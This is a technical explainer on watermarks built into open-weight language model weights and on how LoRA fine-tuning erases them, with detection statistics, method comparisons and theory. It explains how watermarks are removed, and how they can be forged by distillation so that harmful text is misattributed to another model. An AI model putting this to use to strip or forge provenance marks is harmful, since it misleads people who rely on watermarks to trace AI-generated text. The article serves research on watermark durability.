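# How low-rank fine-tuning removes watermarks embedded in language model weights

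## Text watermarks and low-rank fine-tuning: the basics

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that readers do not notice but a program with the right key can detect. Detecting it is good evidence that the text came from a marked model. Most text watermarks depend on the software that runs the model. This works for a company that keeps its model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) on its own machines, but not for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Researchers have therefore tried building the watermark into the weights.

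People who download open-weight models often train them further, which can gradually erase the watermark. A popular method that needs relatively little compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested several weight-based watermarks against LoRA and other common modifications and concluded that none was durable enough. How much of a watermark LoRA erases depends on the watermark, the training data and the length of training.

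### How a watermark gets into text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Software outside the model then picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling) and sometimes by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). The software appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

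Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put their watermark between the logits and the draw. The scheme goes by KGW, after the first three authors' initials, and does the following at every step:

1. Hash the previous token with a secret key, and seed a random number generator with the result.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which gets a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which gets the rest.
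3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply softmax and sample as usual.

Later variants hash several preceding tokens instead of one. In both cases the lists change from position to position, so the text does not overuse a fixed set of words that would reveal the watermark.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the draw by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. The effect is larger when the model has many plausible tokens to choose from. With γ at 0.5 and a great many equally likely tokens, the green half goes from 50% of the probability to about 88%. But after "Barack", a model may put 99% on "Obama", which keeps at least 93% even if it is red. The scheme is designed this way because a stricter version, which bans red tokens outright, makes the model write badly wherever there is only one sensible next word. The drawback of the softer rule is that predictable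 text (Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a line of computer code and memorised passages as examples) carries very little watermark.

### Detection as a statistical test

Detecting KGW does not require the model. Anyone with the key and the hash function can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many of a text's T tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γT times by luck. The score z measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

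z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Unwatermarked texts of that length would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5, a z of about 8.4. With the threshold set at z = 4, or roughly 128 green tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts and should flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked ones. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had few plausible words to choose from.

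The figure of 3 in 100,000 is correct only if each token's colour is independent of the others. But a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time, so a person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green can set off the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

Text length also matters, because z grows with the square root of T. Suppose fine-tuning cut the green share from 80% to 60%. A 200-token text would then score about 2.8 on average, below a detection threshold of 4, while a 400-token text with the same share would average 4, exactly at the threshold. A claim that the watermark is gone is therefore only meaningful for a stated length and threshold.

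### TPR, FPR and AUROC

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts that a detector wrongly flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it catches. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so a TPR is hard to interpret without its corresponding FPR. Durability studies mostly report the TPR at an FPR fixed in advance, such as 1% or 5%. For KGW, the threshold determines the FPR. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the share of watermarked texts the detector misses depends on the text's entropy, meaning how uncertain the choice of each next token was.

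A 5% false-positive rate is lenient. A platform that screened a million human-written posts at that rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 10,000 at 1% and about 30 at KGW's threshold of z = 4. Gloaguen and colleagues use 5% for their main results but say it is high for practical use. They chose it partly because earlier work used it and partly because existing weight-based watermarks are too weak for a stricter setting to be informative.

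AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random watermarked text scores above a random unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It can make a weak watermark look easier to detect than it is. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate a KGW variant that hashes the two preceding tokens, and got an AUROC of 0.80. But the median p-value of the model's texts was 0.1, where the p-value is the chance that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. Even a detector that flagged one human text in ten would therefore miss about half of the model's texts.

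Some detectors compare two models instead of counting green tokens. They compute a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the log of how much more probable a text is under the watermarked model than under the original. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) shows that if the original model wrote the text, the chance that the LLR summed over the text reaches a threshold τ is at most e^−τ. A threshold of 4.6 therefore limits false positives to about 1%. This bound does not cover text written by people or other models. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) points out that the typical LLR of unwatermarked text varies with its source, so no single p-value is valid for all such text. Whoever runs the detector therefore has to set the threshold using sample texts, and the false positive rate holds only for similar texts.

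### Why the sampling software is the wrong place for an open model

The original version of KGW works at inference time. The software that picks each token adds the bias, and the model's weights don't change. Google's SynthID Text acts at the same point. Google tells developers that it needs no extra training, only a configuration that they pass to the function that generates text. Hugging Face, the company behind the main platform for sharing models, shows in *Introducing SynthID Text* that this takes one extra argument in one function call in its software library.

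Anyone who runs an open-weight model writes that function call, and if they leave out the watermarking argument, the text has no watermark. This can happen unintentionally. Gu and colleagues observe that the software a person uses may leave watermarking off by default or not support it at all.

An embedded watermark avoids this problem because the model's own weights produce the biased probabilities, so ordinary sampling yields watermarked text. Developers can embed one by training a model to imitate its own watermarked output or by editing some of the weights directly. Changing the sampling settings does not help a user remove it. Gu and colleagues trained a model to imitate KGW with one hashed token and δ = 2. Its texts had a median p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ under plain sampling and 10⁻¹² under greedy decoding, so the watermark was, if anything, easier to detect without randomness. To remove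 an embedded watermark, a user therefore has to alter either the generated text or the model's weights.

### What LoRA changes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning updates all of the weights, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, and restricted the training accordingly. For a weight matrix W they used

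W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is frozen, and training updates only A and B, which together make up the adapter. If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank of the addition. The constant α sets the scale of the addition. A starts out random and B starts as all zeros, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full count. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stores the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes for an adapter of rank 4 on two kinds of matrix.

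LoRA can affect more than 1% of a model's behaviour even though it trains few parameters, because the product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix and adding it generally changes every entry of W. The rank limits how varied these changes can be, since each of the 4096 columns of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. Whether such a constrained change can undo a watermark depends on how the watermark altered the weights and on what behaviour the training data reinforces.

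A user can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it with the original model, or merge it by computing W′ once and storing the result in place of W. The merged model has the same shape and size as the original and runs at the same speed. PEFT, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, has a function that does the merge and returns a standalone model. The choice makes little difference to the watermark, because the model generates text using the sum of W and the adapter's update in both cases. With a separate adapter, however, the watermarked W stays unchanged on disk, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

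### Which matrices get an adapter

Each layer of a modern language model has an attention block, with query, key, value and output matrices, and a second block (the MLP) that usually holds more of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. By default, PEFT adds adapters only to the query and value matrices, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide, but users can change one setting to add them to all linear layers. Raschka explains in *Where to insert LoRA adapters* that the default comes from an experiment in the original paper that never tried the MLP. He considers adapters on all linear layers the stronger choice for current models.

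*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, supports that view. In its experiments, attention-only LoRA learned less well than MLP-only LoRA even when the two trained about the same number of parameters. With adapters on all the matrices, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of this kind of work. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some runs, it also fell behind when each training step used a large batch of examples, regardless of rank.

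In durability tests, "LoRA" may refer to quite different treatments from one paper to the next. Gloaguen and colleagues used rank 16 and α = 32 on the four attention matrices. *MarkTune* (2025), a study of a later weight-based watermark, used rank 8 and α = 16 on the MLP matrices and on the unembedding matrix, the last one in the model, which produces the logits. An adapter on the unembedding matrix can change the logits directly, while one in the attention blocks can affect them only through later parts of the model.

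The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, but Gloaguen and colleagues give a single rate, 10⁻⁵, for both. Their LoRA runs therefore probably changed the model less than a practitioner's would after tuning the settings. If LoRA removes less of a watermark than full fine-tuning in such a comparison, the learning rate may explain some of the difference.

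### Durability, robustness and two kinds of user

Gloaguen and colleagues use *durability* to mean how well a watermark can still be detected after someone changes the model's weights. They test fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (setting some of them to zero) and merging with another model. Robustness to editing is how well the watermark can still be detected after changes to the text, such as swapped words, deletions and paraphrase. Older papers nearly always use "robustness" in this sense.

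A watermark can be robust to text edits but have little durability when someone changes the model or how it is run. KGW resists editing well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, under the strict version, a 1,000-token text still has a z-score of about 6.3 after an adversary who knows the lists alters 200 tokens in the most damaging way. But KGW is applied at inference time, so it has no real durability, because anyone running the weights can leave it out. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in models they trained to imitate watermarks. The watermarks stayed detectable after random edits to 20–30% of the tokens, but further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed them. A claim that an embedded watermark is "robust" therefore can't be applied to LoRA without knowing whether the tests edited the text or changed the weights.

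Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want to adapt it to a task, such as answering medical questions or writing in a house style, and may not know that it has a watermark. If they remove the watermark, they do so by accident. Gloaguen and colleagues centre their definition on these users, citing almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face with more than 200 million combined downloads. A developer who wants to recognise text from its model in everyday use needs a watermark that survives this kind of fine-tuning.

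The other user wants to remove the watermark. Shekhar and colleagues model this person as an attacker who has the watermarked weights and can test modifications on sample data before choosing one. The verifier keeps private copies of both the original and the watermarked model. The attacker may well run the same LoRA software as the hobbyist, but can choose the data and settings for their effect on the watermark.

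Most published tests use ordinary datasets chosen without regard to the watermark, so they measure accidental loss. A failure in such a test is evidence that the watermark is vulnerable to both accidental and deliberate removal, because an attacker can run the same fine-tuning as a hobbyist. A pass is weaker evidence of robustness, because it shows only that the watermark survived one dataset at one set of settings, and an attacker would try others.

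## Ways of building a watermark into the weights

Distillation embeds a watermark by training a model to imitate a watermarked one. GaussMark, OpenStamp and Unremovable edit the weights directly, while MarkTune starts with an edit and then trains the model to strengthen the watermark. The choice of method affects how well the model writes and determines who can run the detector. Detecting distilled KGW requires only a secret key, but detecting GaussMark, MarkTune or OpenStamp also requires the original, unwatermarked weights, which the developer has to keep private.

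### Distillation

Gu and colleagues start with a teacher model whose sampling software applies a watermark, then train a student model to write the same kind of text under ordinary sampling. They tried two training objectives.

Logit-based distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a training text, the teacher computes its logits, the watermarking rule adjusts them, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the result. For a text x, the loss is

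L_logit = Σ_t KL( f(p_teacher(· | x_<t)) ‖ p_student(· | x_<t) )

Here x_<t is the text before position t, and f is the watermarking rule. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The loss doesn't use the actual next token, so ordinary web text works as training data. The teacher and student must share a vocabulary, and it helps if the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

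In sampling-based distillation, the teacher first writes a large set of watermarked texts. The student then trains on them in the standard way, which raises the probability of each token the teacher chose:

L_sampling = −Σ_t log p_student(x_t | x_<t)

Training the student on text from the teacher is slower, because the teacher has to generate all of that text, but it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities or a shared vocabulary. Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, as both teacher and student. They used about 164 million tokens of training text for each method.

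Training can change any of the student's weights, so no particular matrix holds the watermark. Detection uses the teacher's watermark detector, so distilled KGW is detected with KGW's green-token count.

Keeping the key secret does not prevent forgery, because someone without it can still use sampling-based distillation to teach a model the watermark. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on text from a watermarked version of Llama 2-Chat. Alpaca-7B's harmful answers then had a median watermark p-value of 0.002, so a detector could wrongly attribute them to Llama 2-Chat.

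### Which watermarks a model can learn

A student learns some watermarks much better than others. For KGW, the main factor is how many preceding tokens the rule hashes to choose the green list. With none, the list is the same everywhere. These are the median p-values that Gu and colleagues measured on 200-token texts, where unwatermarked text would give 0.5:

| Tokens hashed | δ | Inference-time KGW | Logit-based distillation | Sampling-based distillation |
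|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ | 0.02 |

Hashing two tokens probably makes the watermark harder to learn because the student has to memorise more green lists. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so hashing one token gives up to 32,000 green lists. Hashing two gives about a billion, which is several times the number of tokens in the training text. More training helps, but slowly. When Gu and colleagues trained the two-token version five times as long, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

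They found similar results with two other watermarks. Aar, devised by Scott Aaronson, hashes preceding tokens to give every candidate a score, then picks a token with both a high score and a high probability. With logit-based distillation, the student learned Aar well when it hashed two tokens (a median p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹²) but hardly at all when it hashed four (0.4). KTH, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, takes its scores from a long secret sequence instead of a hash. The student learned it almost perfectly when the sequence always started at the same point. When the start could vary among 256 points, the AUROC fell to 0.85 with logit-based distillation and 0.97 with sampling-based distillation.

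Watermarks that are easy to learn also tend to distort the text more. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how poorly another, usually larger, model predicts the text. Lower is generally better, although repetitive text also scores low. Unwatermarked text from Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.8. With one hashed token and δ = 2, inference-time KGW raised this to 16.5 and logit-based distillation raised it to 17.6, so most of the loss in quality came from KGW itself rather than from distillation. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same settings, with γ = 0.25, for the distilled KGW in their durability tests.

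### Unremovable: noise on the output bias

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposed editing the weights without training the model. Some models have an output bias, a constant for each token in the vocabulary that is added to the token's logit in every context. The developer adds to each constant a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. Later papers call this method Unremovable.

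The watermark shifts the model's preferences in the same way every time it samples. At ε = 0.8, a token whose random number is one standard deviation above zero gets about 2.2 times its usual weight. To detect the watermark, the developer adds up the random numbers for each distinct token in a text. The sum should be near zero for ordinary text and clearly positive for watermarked text. Christ and colleagues found that this works better than counting how many tokens have a positive number, because the largest numbers carry the most information. The text detector needs only the list of random numbers, which is the secret key.

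A second detector works on a suspect model's weights. It subtracts the original biases from the suspect model's biases and checks whether the difference aligns with the key.

In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the text detector identified at least 80% of watermarked responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. This figure excludes responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens, which provide little data for the detector. Strong noise produces more of these responses by making the model repeat itself, so the overall detection rate was probably somewhat lower.

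The name refers to a mathematical guarantee that depends on assumptions about what an attacker knows. More fundamentally, Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open-weight architecture has an output bias. The developer would have to add one, and a user could switch it off. If the original model had no bias, the added bias would also be identical to the secret key, so the released file would expose the key. The watermark also favors the same tokens in every context, and Bakshi and colleagues warn that people can reverse-engineer this kind of watermark even without the file.

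### GaussMark: noise in weights the model already has

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds the noise to existing weights, so it needs no extra component. To embed the watermark, the developer chooses d weights, such as one matrix in one layer, draws a key ξ of d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and adds ξ to the chosen weights. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, Bakshi and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.04 to one MLP matrix in the 27th layer; the matrix has about 45 million entries.

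This noise does not favour a fixed list of tokens. Its effect on each logit depends on the context and on all the later layers, so there is nothing simple to count. The detector instead runs the text y through the original model and computes a gradient g(y). For each of the d chosen weights, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the text would rise if that weight increased slightly. The test statistic is

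ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ / (σ‖g(y)‖)

The numerator multiplies each entry of the key by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. ‖g(y)‖ is the length of the gradient. For small noise, the numerator is approximately the log-likelihood ratio:

log p_watermarked(y) − log p_original(y) ≈ ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩

On average, the noise makes the watermarked model's text more likely, so the key and the text's gradient tend to align and ψ tends to be positive.

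GaussMark's main statistical advantage is that ψ has a known distribution for text unrelated to the key. For such text, g(y) is a fixed list of numbers, so the numerator of ψ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws. That sum is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g(y)‖. Dividing it by σ‖g(y)‖ gives a standard normal variable, whether a person or another model wrote the text. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%. Unlike KGW's calculation, this one does not assume that tokens are independent.

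The 1% false positive rate refers to the random draw of the key. But a developer uses one key on many texts, and if those texts have similar gradients, their scores can be off in the same direction. The evidence so far is reassuring. *MarkTune* tested text marked with one key against other, independently drawn keys, and the detection rates stayed close to the intended false positive rate.

Gloaguen and colleagues treat Unremovable as a special case of the method. When the chosen weights are the output biases, the gradient for a token is the number of times it appears in the text minus the number expected under the original model. The numerator then becomes the sum of the text's random numbers minus the sum expected under the original model.

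GaussMark's detector is more demanding to run because it needs the original model and a partial backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients. The developer must keep the key and the original values of the chosen weights secret, because anyone with those values can subtract them from the released weights to recover ξ.

The developer also has to choose where to add the noise and how much to add. *MarkTune* proves that the average KL divergence between the watermarked and original models is at most a constant times σ²d. The chance of missing a watermarked text falls exponentially as d grows, at a rate that depends on σ. More noise therefore makes detection easier but raises the limit on how far the text can drift from the original model's. The best settings vary by model. For Mistral-7B, Bakshi and colleagues used the 20th layer and a σ of 0.005, one-eighth of the value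 for Llama-2-7B.

### MarkTune: training on the detector's score

MarkTune adds reinforcement learning to GaussMark. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Here the reward is ψ, GaussMark's own test statistic. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a key with a small σ and add it to the chosen weights, which gives a weak watermark.
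2. Have the watermarked model continue a set of prompts from web pages.
3. Compute ψ for each continuation, using an untouched copy of the original model.
4. Update the model to make high-scoring continuations more likely, with a penalty for poor text, and return to step 2.

Training maximises the average ψ minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much text quality counts. Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalises distance from the original model, but strengthening a watermark necessarily increases that distance. MarkTune's penalty is instead based on how badly the model predicts human text, or on its KL divergence from a stronger model of the same family. When *MarkTune* tested the standard penalty for comparison, the result was no better than GaussMark at the same text quality.

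The detector and the secrets are the same as GaussMark's. The false positive calculation still holds after training, because ψ depends only on the key, the text and the original model.

An earlier method, by Xu and colleagues, trains a detector along with the language model. As Gloaguen and colleagues describe it, the detector learns to give high scores to the watermarked model's text and low scores to other text. The language model learns to write text that the detector scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The developer doesn't specify in advance what the watermark should look like, and has to keep the detector private.

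Others have had trouble reproducing this method. When Bakshi and colleagues tried, the detector caught only 25% of texts at a 1% false positive rate under ordinary sampling. It caught 99% under greedy decoding, but 58% of the three-token sequences in those texts were repeats, compared with 3% under ordinary sampling. *MarkTune* left the method out of its comparison because its watermark could not be meaningfully detected under ordinary sampling. These two failures suggest that the method is hard to train, though they don't prove that it can't work.

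### OpenStamp: green lists in the output layer

OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, returns to green lists and builds them into the unembedding matrix, U. Just before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. Multiplying U by h gives the logits. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, which adds ΔWh to the logits.

The difficulty is that a matrix multiplication cannot carry out KGW's hash. Bakshi and colleagues instead make a fixed set of 254 green lists and let the hidden state determine which one applies. They build the change from three matrices:

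ΔW = GSP

The matrices act on the hidden state from right to left:

- **P groups contexts by meaning.** It is a d × d matrix that transforms h so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Bakshi and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs, each consisting of a hidden state and a summary of the same text's meaning from a separate embedding model.
- **S chooses the list.** They sorted the transformed hidden states into clusters, one per green list, and fitted S to predict the cluster. Its output is 254 numbers, ideally a 1 for the right cluster and 0 for the others.
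- **G applies the list.** It has one row per vocabulary token and one column per list. An entry is δ if the token is green on that list and 0 if it is not. A secret seed determines which tokens are green.

If S gave exactly 1 for list 17 and 0 for the rest, G would add δ to every token on list 17. KGW makes the same adjustment, but it chooses the list from the previous token rather than from the meaning of the context. In practice, S partly activates several lists at once. The signal passes through 254 numbers on its way to the logits, so ΔW has rank at most 254, even though the matrix it changes has d = 4096 columns in a model such as Llama-2-7B.

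P is meant to make the watermark more robust to editing, because a paraphrase should lead to a similar choice of lists. After another model paraphrased Llama-2-7B's watermarked text, the detector still caught 91% of it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 76% without P.

The detector computes the average log-likelihood ratio per token:

LLR = (1/T) Σ_t log [ p_watermarked(x_t | x_<t) / p_original(x_t | x_<t) ]

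The two models differ only in the last matrix, so a single run through the earlier layers provides the hidden states for both. The detector needs U and ΔW but not the user's prompt. The developer keeps U and ΔW private and offers detection as an online service.

### Why the LLR has no universal p-value

GaussMark's false positive rate, like KGW's, does not depend on who wrote the text, but OpenStamp's does because the typical LLR of unwatermarked text varies with its source.

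As a simplified example, suppose that a great many next tokens are equally likely and one green list is active, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 1. Each green token adds about 0.64 to the LLR, and each red token subtracts about 0.36. The LLR averages about +0.12 per token for text from the watermarked model and about −0.11 for text from the original model. For 200-token texts, a threshold of about −0.04 per token would wrongly flag 1% of the original model's text.

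When only one token is plausible at each point in a piece of code, both models give that token nearly all the probability, so the LLR is close to 0 with or without a watermark. The threshold of −0.04 would flag almost all of this code. A developer would have to set a separate threshold for code.

OpenStamp could instead count green tokens, which would give a proper p-value. Bakshi and colleagues tried this and detected 86% of watermarked texts at a 1% FPR and 51% at 0.1%, while the LLR detected all of them at both rates. Counting discards information because it relies on the assumption that one list is active at a time. They chose the LLR and list its lack of a statistical guarantee among the method's limitations.

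### Why the original weights must be private

OpenStamp cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. Anyone with both versions of the unembedding matrix can subtract one from the other to get ΔW exactly, then use it to remove the watermark perfectly or run the detector. They could also keep using the original model, which defeats every embedded watermark, including distilled KGW, where subtracting the weights does not directly reveal the key.

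The developer therefore has to add the watermark before first releasing the model. Bakshi and colleagues released watermarked versions of four popular open-weight models, but by their own reasoning these can only serve as demonstrations.

### Detection and text quality before any fine-tuning

*MarkTune* compares several methods on 200-token continuations of news articles, with 500 prompts for each model. The true positive rate (TPR) is measured at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The two rows for inference-time KGW use different settings, and SynthID is Google's inference-time watermark.

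| Method | Llama-2-7B: TPR | Perplexity | Qwen3-4B: TPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 6.55 | – | 4.92 |
| Inference-time KGW, setting 1 | 88.6% | 7.09 | 96.4% | 5.51 |
| Inference-time KGW, setting 2 | 99.6% | 8.14 | 99.8% | 6.65 |
| SynthID | 99.4% | 6.73 | 98.6% | 5.05 |
| Distilled KGW | 58.2% | 7.04 | 76.2% | 5.54 |
| GaussMark | 71.2% | 6.78 | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | 98.2% | 6.75 | 96.4% | 5.04 |

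MarkTune comes close to SynthID in both detection and quality, even though it needs no special sampling software. On answers to general-interest questions, its true positive rate was 93.0% for Llama-2-7B and 94.2% for Qwen3-4B. It also did much better than GaussMark on a coding benchmark, probably because GaussMark needs much more noise to reach a useful detection rate.

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with a different set of methods. Each cell below gives the TPR for Llama-2-7B, then Mistral-7B, again on 200-token texts. The last two columns use a much lower FPR.

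| Method | News, 1% FPR | Scientific papers, 0.1% FPR | Python code, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 98.6%, 99.0% | 88.6%, 98.3% | 13.3%, 19.5% |
| GaussMark | 84.6%, 74.6% | 64.4%, 39.5% | 29.4%, 18.6% |
| Unremovable | 99.4%, 99.6% | 99.7%, 98.7% | 72.0%, 59.9% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 92.3%, 84.2% |

The two papers report conflicting results for distilled KGW. Its detection rate on news is lower than GaussMark's in *MarkTune*'s tests but clearly higher in those of Bakshi and colleagues, probably because Bakshi and colleagues used a stronger watermark. *MarkTune* tuned each method for little loss of quality, and its distilled KGW raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity by only about 7%. Bakshi and colleagues used δ = 2, the setting at which Gu and colleagues saw perplexity rise by nearly 50%. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of text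 quality.

When Bakshi and colleagues compared methods on Llama-2-7B at a perplexity of about 13.3, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of watermarked texts at a 1% FPR. Unremovable detected about 87%, and GaussMark and distilled KGW detected 45–55%. Some of OpenStamp's lead may come from its detector, the LLR. Bakshi and colleagues also used the LLR to rescore news texts from the other methods, run at their standard settings, at a 0.1% FPR. The TPR rose to 100% for distilled KGW and Unremovable on both models. For GaussMark, it rose from 74% to 92% on Llama-2-7B and from 35% to 57% on Mistral-7B. On code, the LLR raised the TPR of inference-time KGW on Llama-2-7B from 49% to 92%, about the same as OpenStamp's. They did not report the rescored results at equal perplexity, so the size of OpenStamp's remaining advantage is unclear.

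OpenStamp's effect on quality varies more across models than its detection rate does. With the same settings on four other models, it detected every watermarked text at a 1% false-positive rate, but perplexity rose by 15% for Olmo-3-7B, 16% for phi-4, 21% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for SmolLM2-1.7B. On three multiple-choice and reading benchmarks, the accuracy of watermarked Llama-2-7B was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. These benchmarks may miss a decline in writing quality because they don't require the model to write at length.

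MarkTune and OpenStamp can't be ranked against each other from these results. Bakshi and colleagues did not test MarkTune, and *MarkTune*'s main comparison leaves out OpenStamp. Perplexities can't be compared across papers either. Unwatermarked news text from Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 6.55 in *MarkTune* and 11.8 in Gu and colleagues' paper, although both used Llama 2 13B to score it. Each paper also ranks its own method first, and Adam Block is an author of both *MarkTune* and *GaussMark*.

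Two watermarks can both have a TPR close to 100% but differ greatly in strength, which affects how well they survive fine-tuning. If a detector's threshold is 4, it will catch watermarks with average scores of 8 and 16 almost every time. If fine-tuning halved both scores, the weaker watermark's average would fall to the threshold and the detector would miss about half of its texts, but it would still catch the stronger one almost every time.

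## Theory: why ordinary training weakens the signal

Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training text. A watermark makes the model slightly worse at predicting unwatermarked text, because it favours tokens that the writer had no special reason to choose. Training on ordinary text therefore tends to shrink the watermark along with the model's other errors.

### The watermark as a prediction error

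A short derivation illustrates this for a single context and a small watermark. Let p be the original model's next-token probabilities. The watermark adds a shift d to the logits, which changes the probabilities to q. Someone then fine-tunes the watermarked model on text whose next token is drawn from p.

The standard training loss is the average of −log q(x) over the tokens x in the training text. Its gradient with respect to the logits is q − p, so a training step of size η changes the logits by

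r = −η(q − p)

This lowers the logits of tokens that the watermark made too likely and raises the others. When d is small,

q − p ≈ Σd

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token draw, with q_i(1 − q_i) on the diagonal and −q_i q_j everywhere else.

Take the evidence for the watermark to be the average LLR of the tokens that the model writes. A small change r in the logits changes this average by about dᵀΣr. Substituting r ≈ −ηΣd gives

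change in evidence ≈ −η dᵀΣΣd = −η‖Σd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so at this level of approximation a training step can't strengthen the watermark. The change is zero only when d shifts every plausible token equally, and then there is no watermark to detect.

For example, suppose one green and one red token would be equally likely without the watermark, which adds 2 to the green token's logit. The green token's probability is then 88%. With η = 1, three training steps reduce it to 78%, 67% and 59%. Its logit advantage falls from 2 to 1.24, 0.69 and 0.36, so each step removes a little under half of what is left.

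The pull is weaker where the next token is predictable. If one token has nearly all the probability, q and p are almost the same and Σ is close to zero. These positions hold little of the watermark, so training mostly affects the positions that the detector depends on.

### Unmarked text and freely movable logits

The derivation assumes that the training text follows p. Real text follows some other distribution s, so the gradient is q − s = (q − p) + (p − s). The first part removes the watermark, and the second teaches the model what is new in the data. A secret key determines which tokens are green, so the second part should favour green tokens about as often as red ones, and its effect on the evidence should roughly average out over many contexts. If the watermarked model wrote the training text, s equals q, so the gradient is zero and training no longer removes the watermark.

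The derivation also assumes that training can move the logits in each context freely. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) accounts for this with a kernel K, a matrix that describes how a push on the logits in one context moves the logits in another. The logits then change by −ηK(q − p), where q − p comes from the training context. If K is the identity matrix, this reduces to the free movement in the illustration.

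Huang and colleagues study how later fine-tuning reverses safety training and other learned behaviour, not watermarks, but the same gradient applies. They split the gradient into a "driving force" from the data and a "rebound force" from the model's own distribution, which pushes against the outputs that are currently most probable. In their experiments, fine-tuning on contrary data reversed learned behaviour in safety, sentiment and other settings. The model also relearned the behaviour faster the second time, which suggests that some trace of it remained after it was no longer visible. The experiments did not test whether a faded watermark leaves a similar trace.

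With shared weights, the change in evidence is still zero or negative if the detector is run on the same mix of contexts as the training data. The effects over all contexts again add up to −η times a squared length, here the length of the watermark's contribution to the gradient of the weights. This result does not carry over to different contexts. If the model is trained on mathematics and the detector is run on news articles, the effect depends on how strongly K links the two, and the watermark could survive in the news articles.

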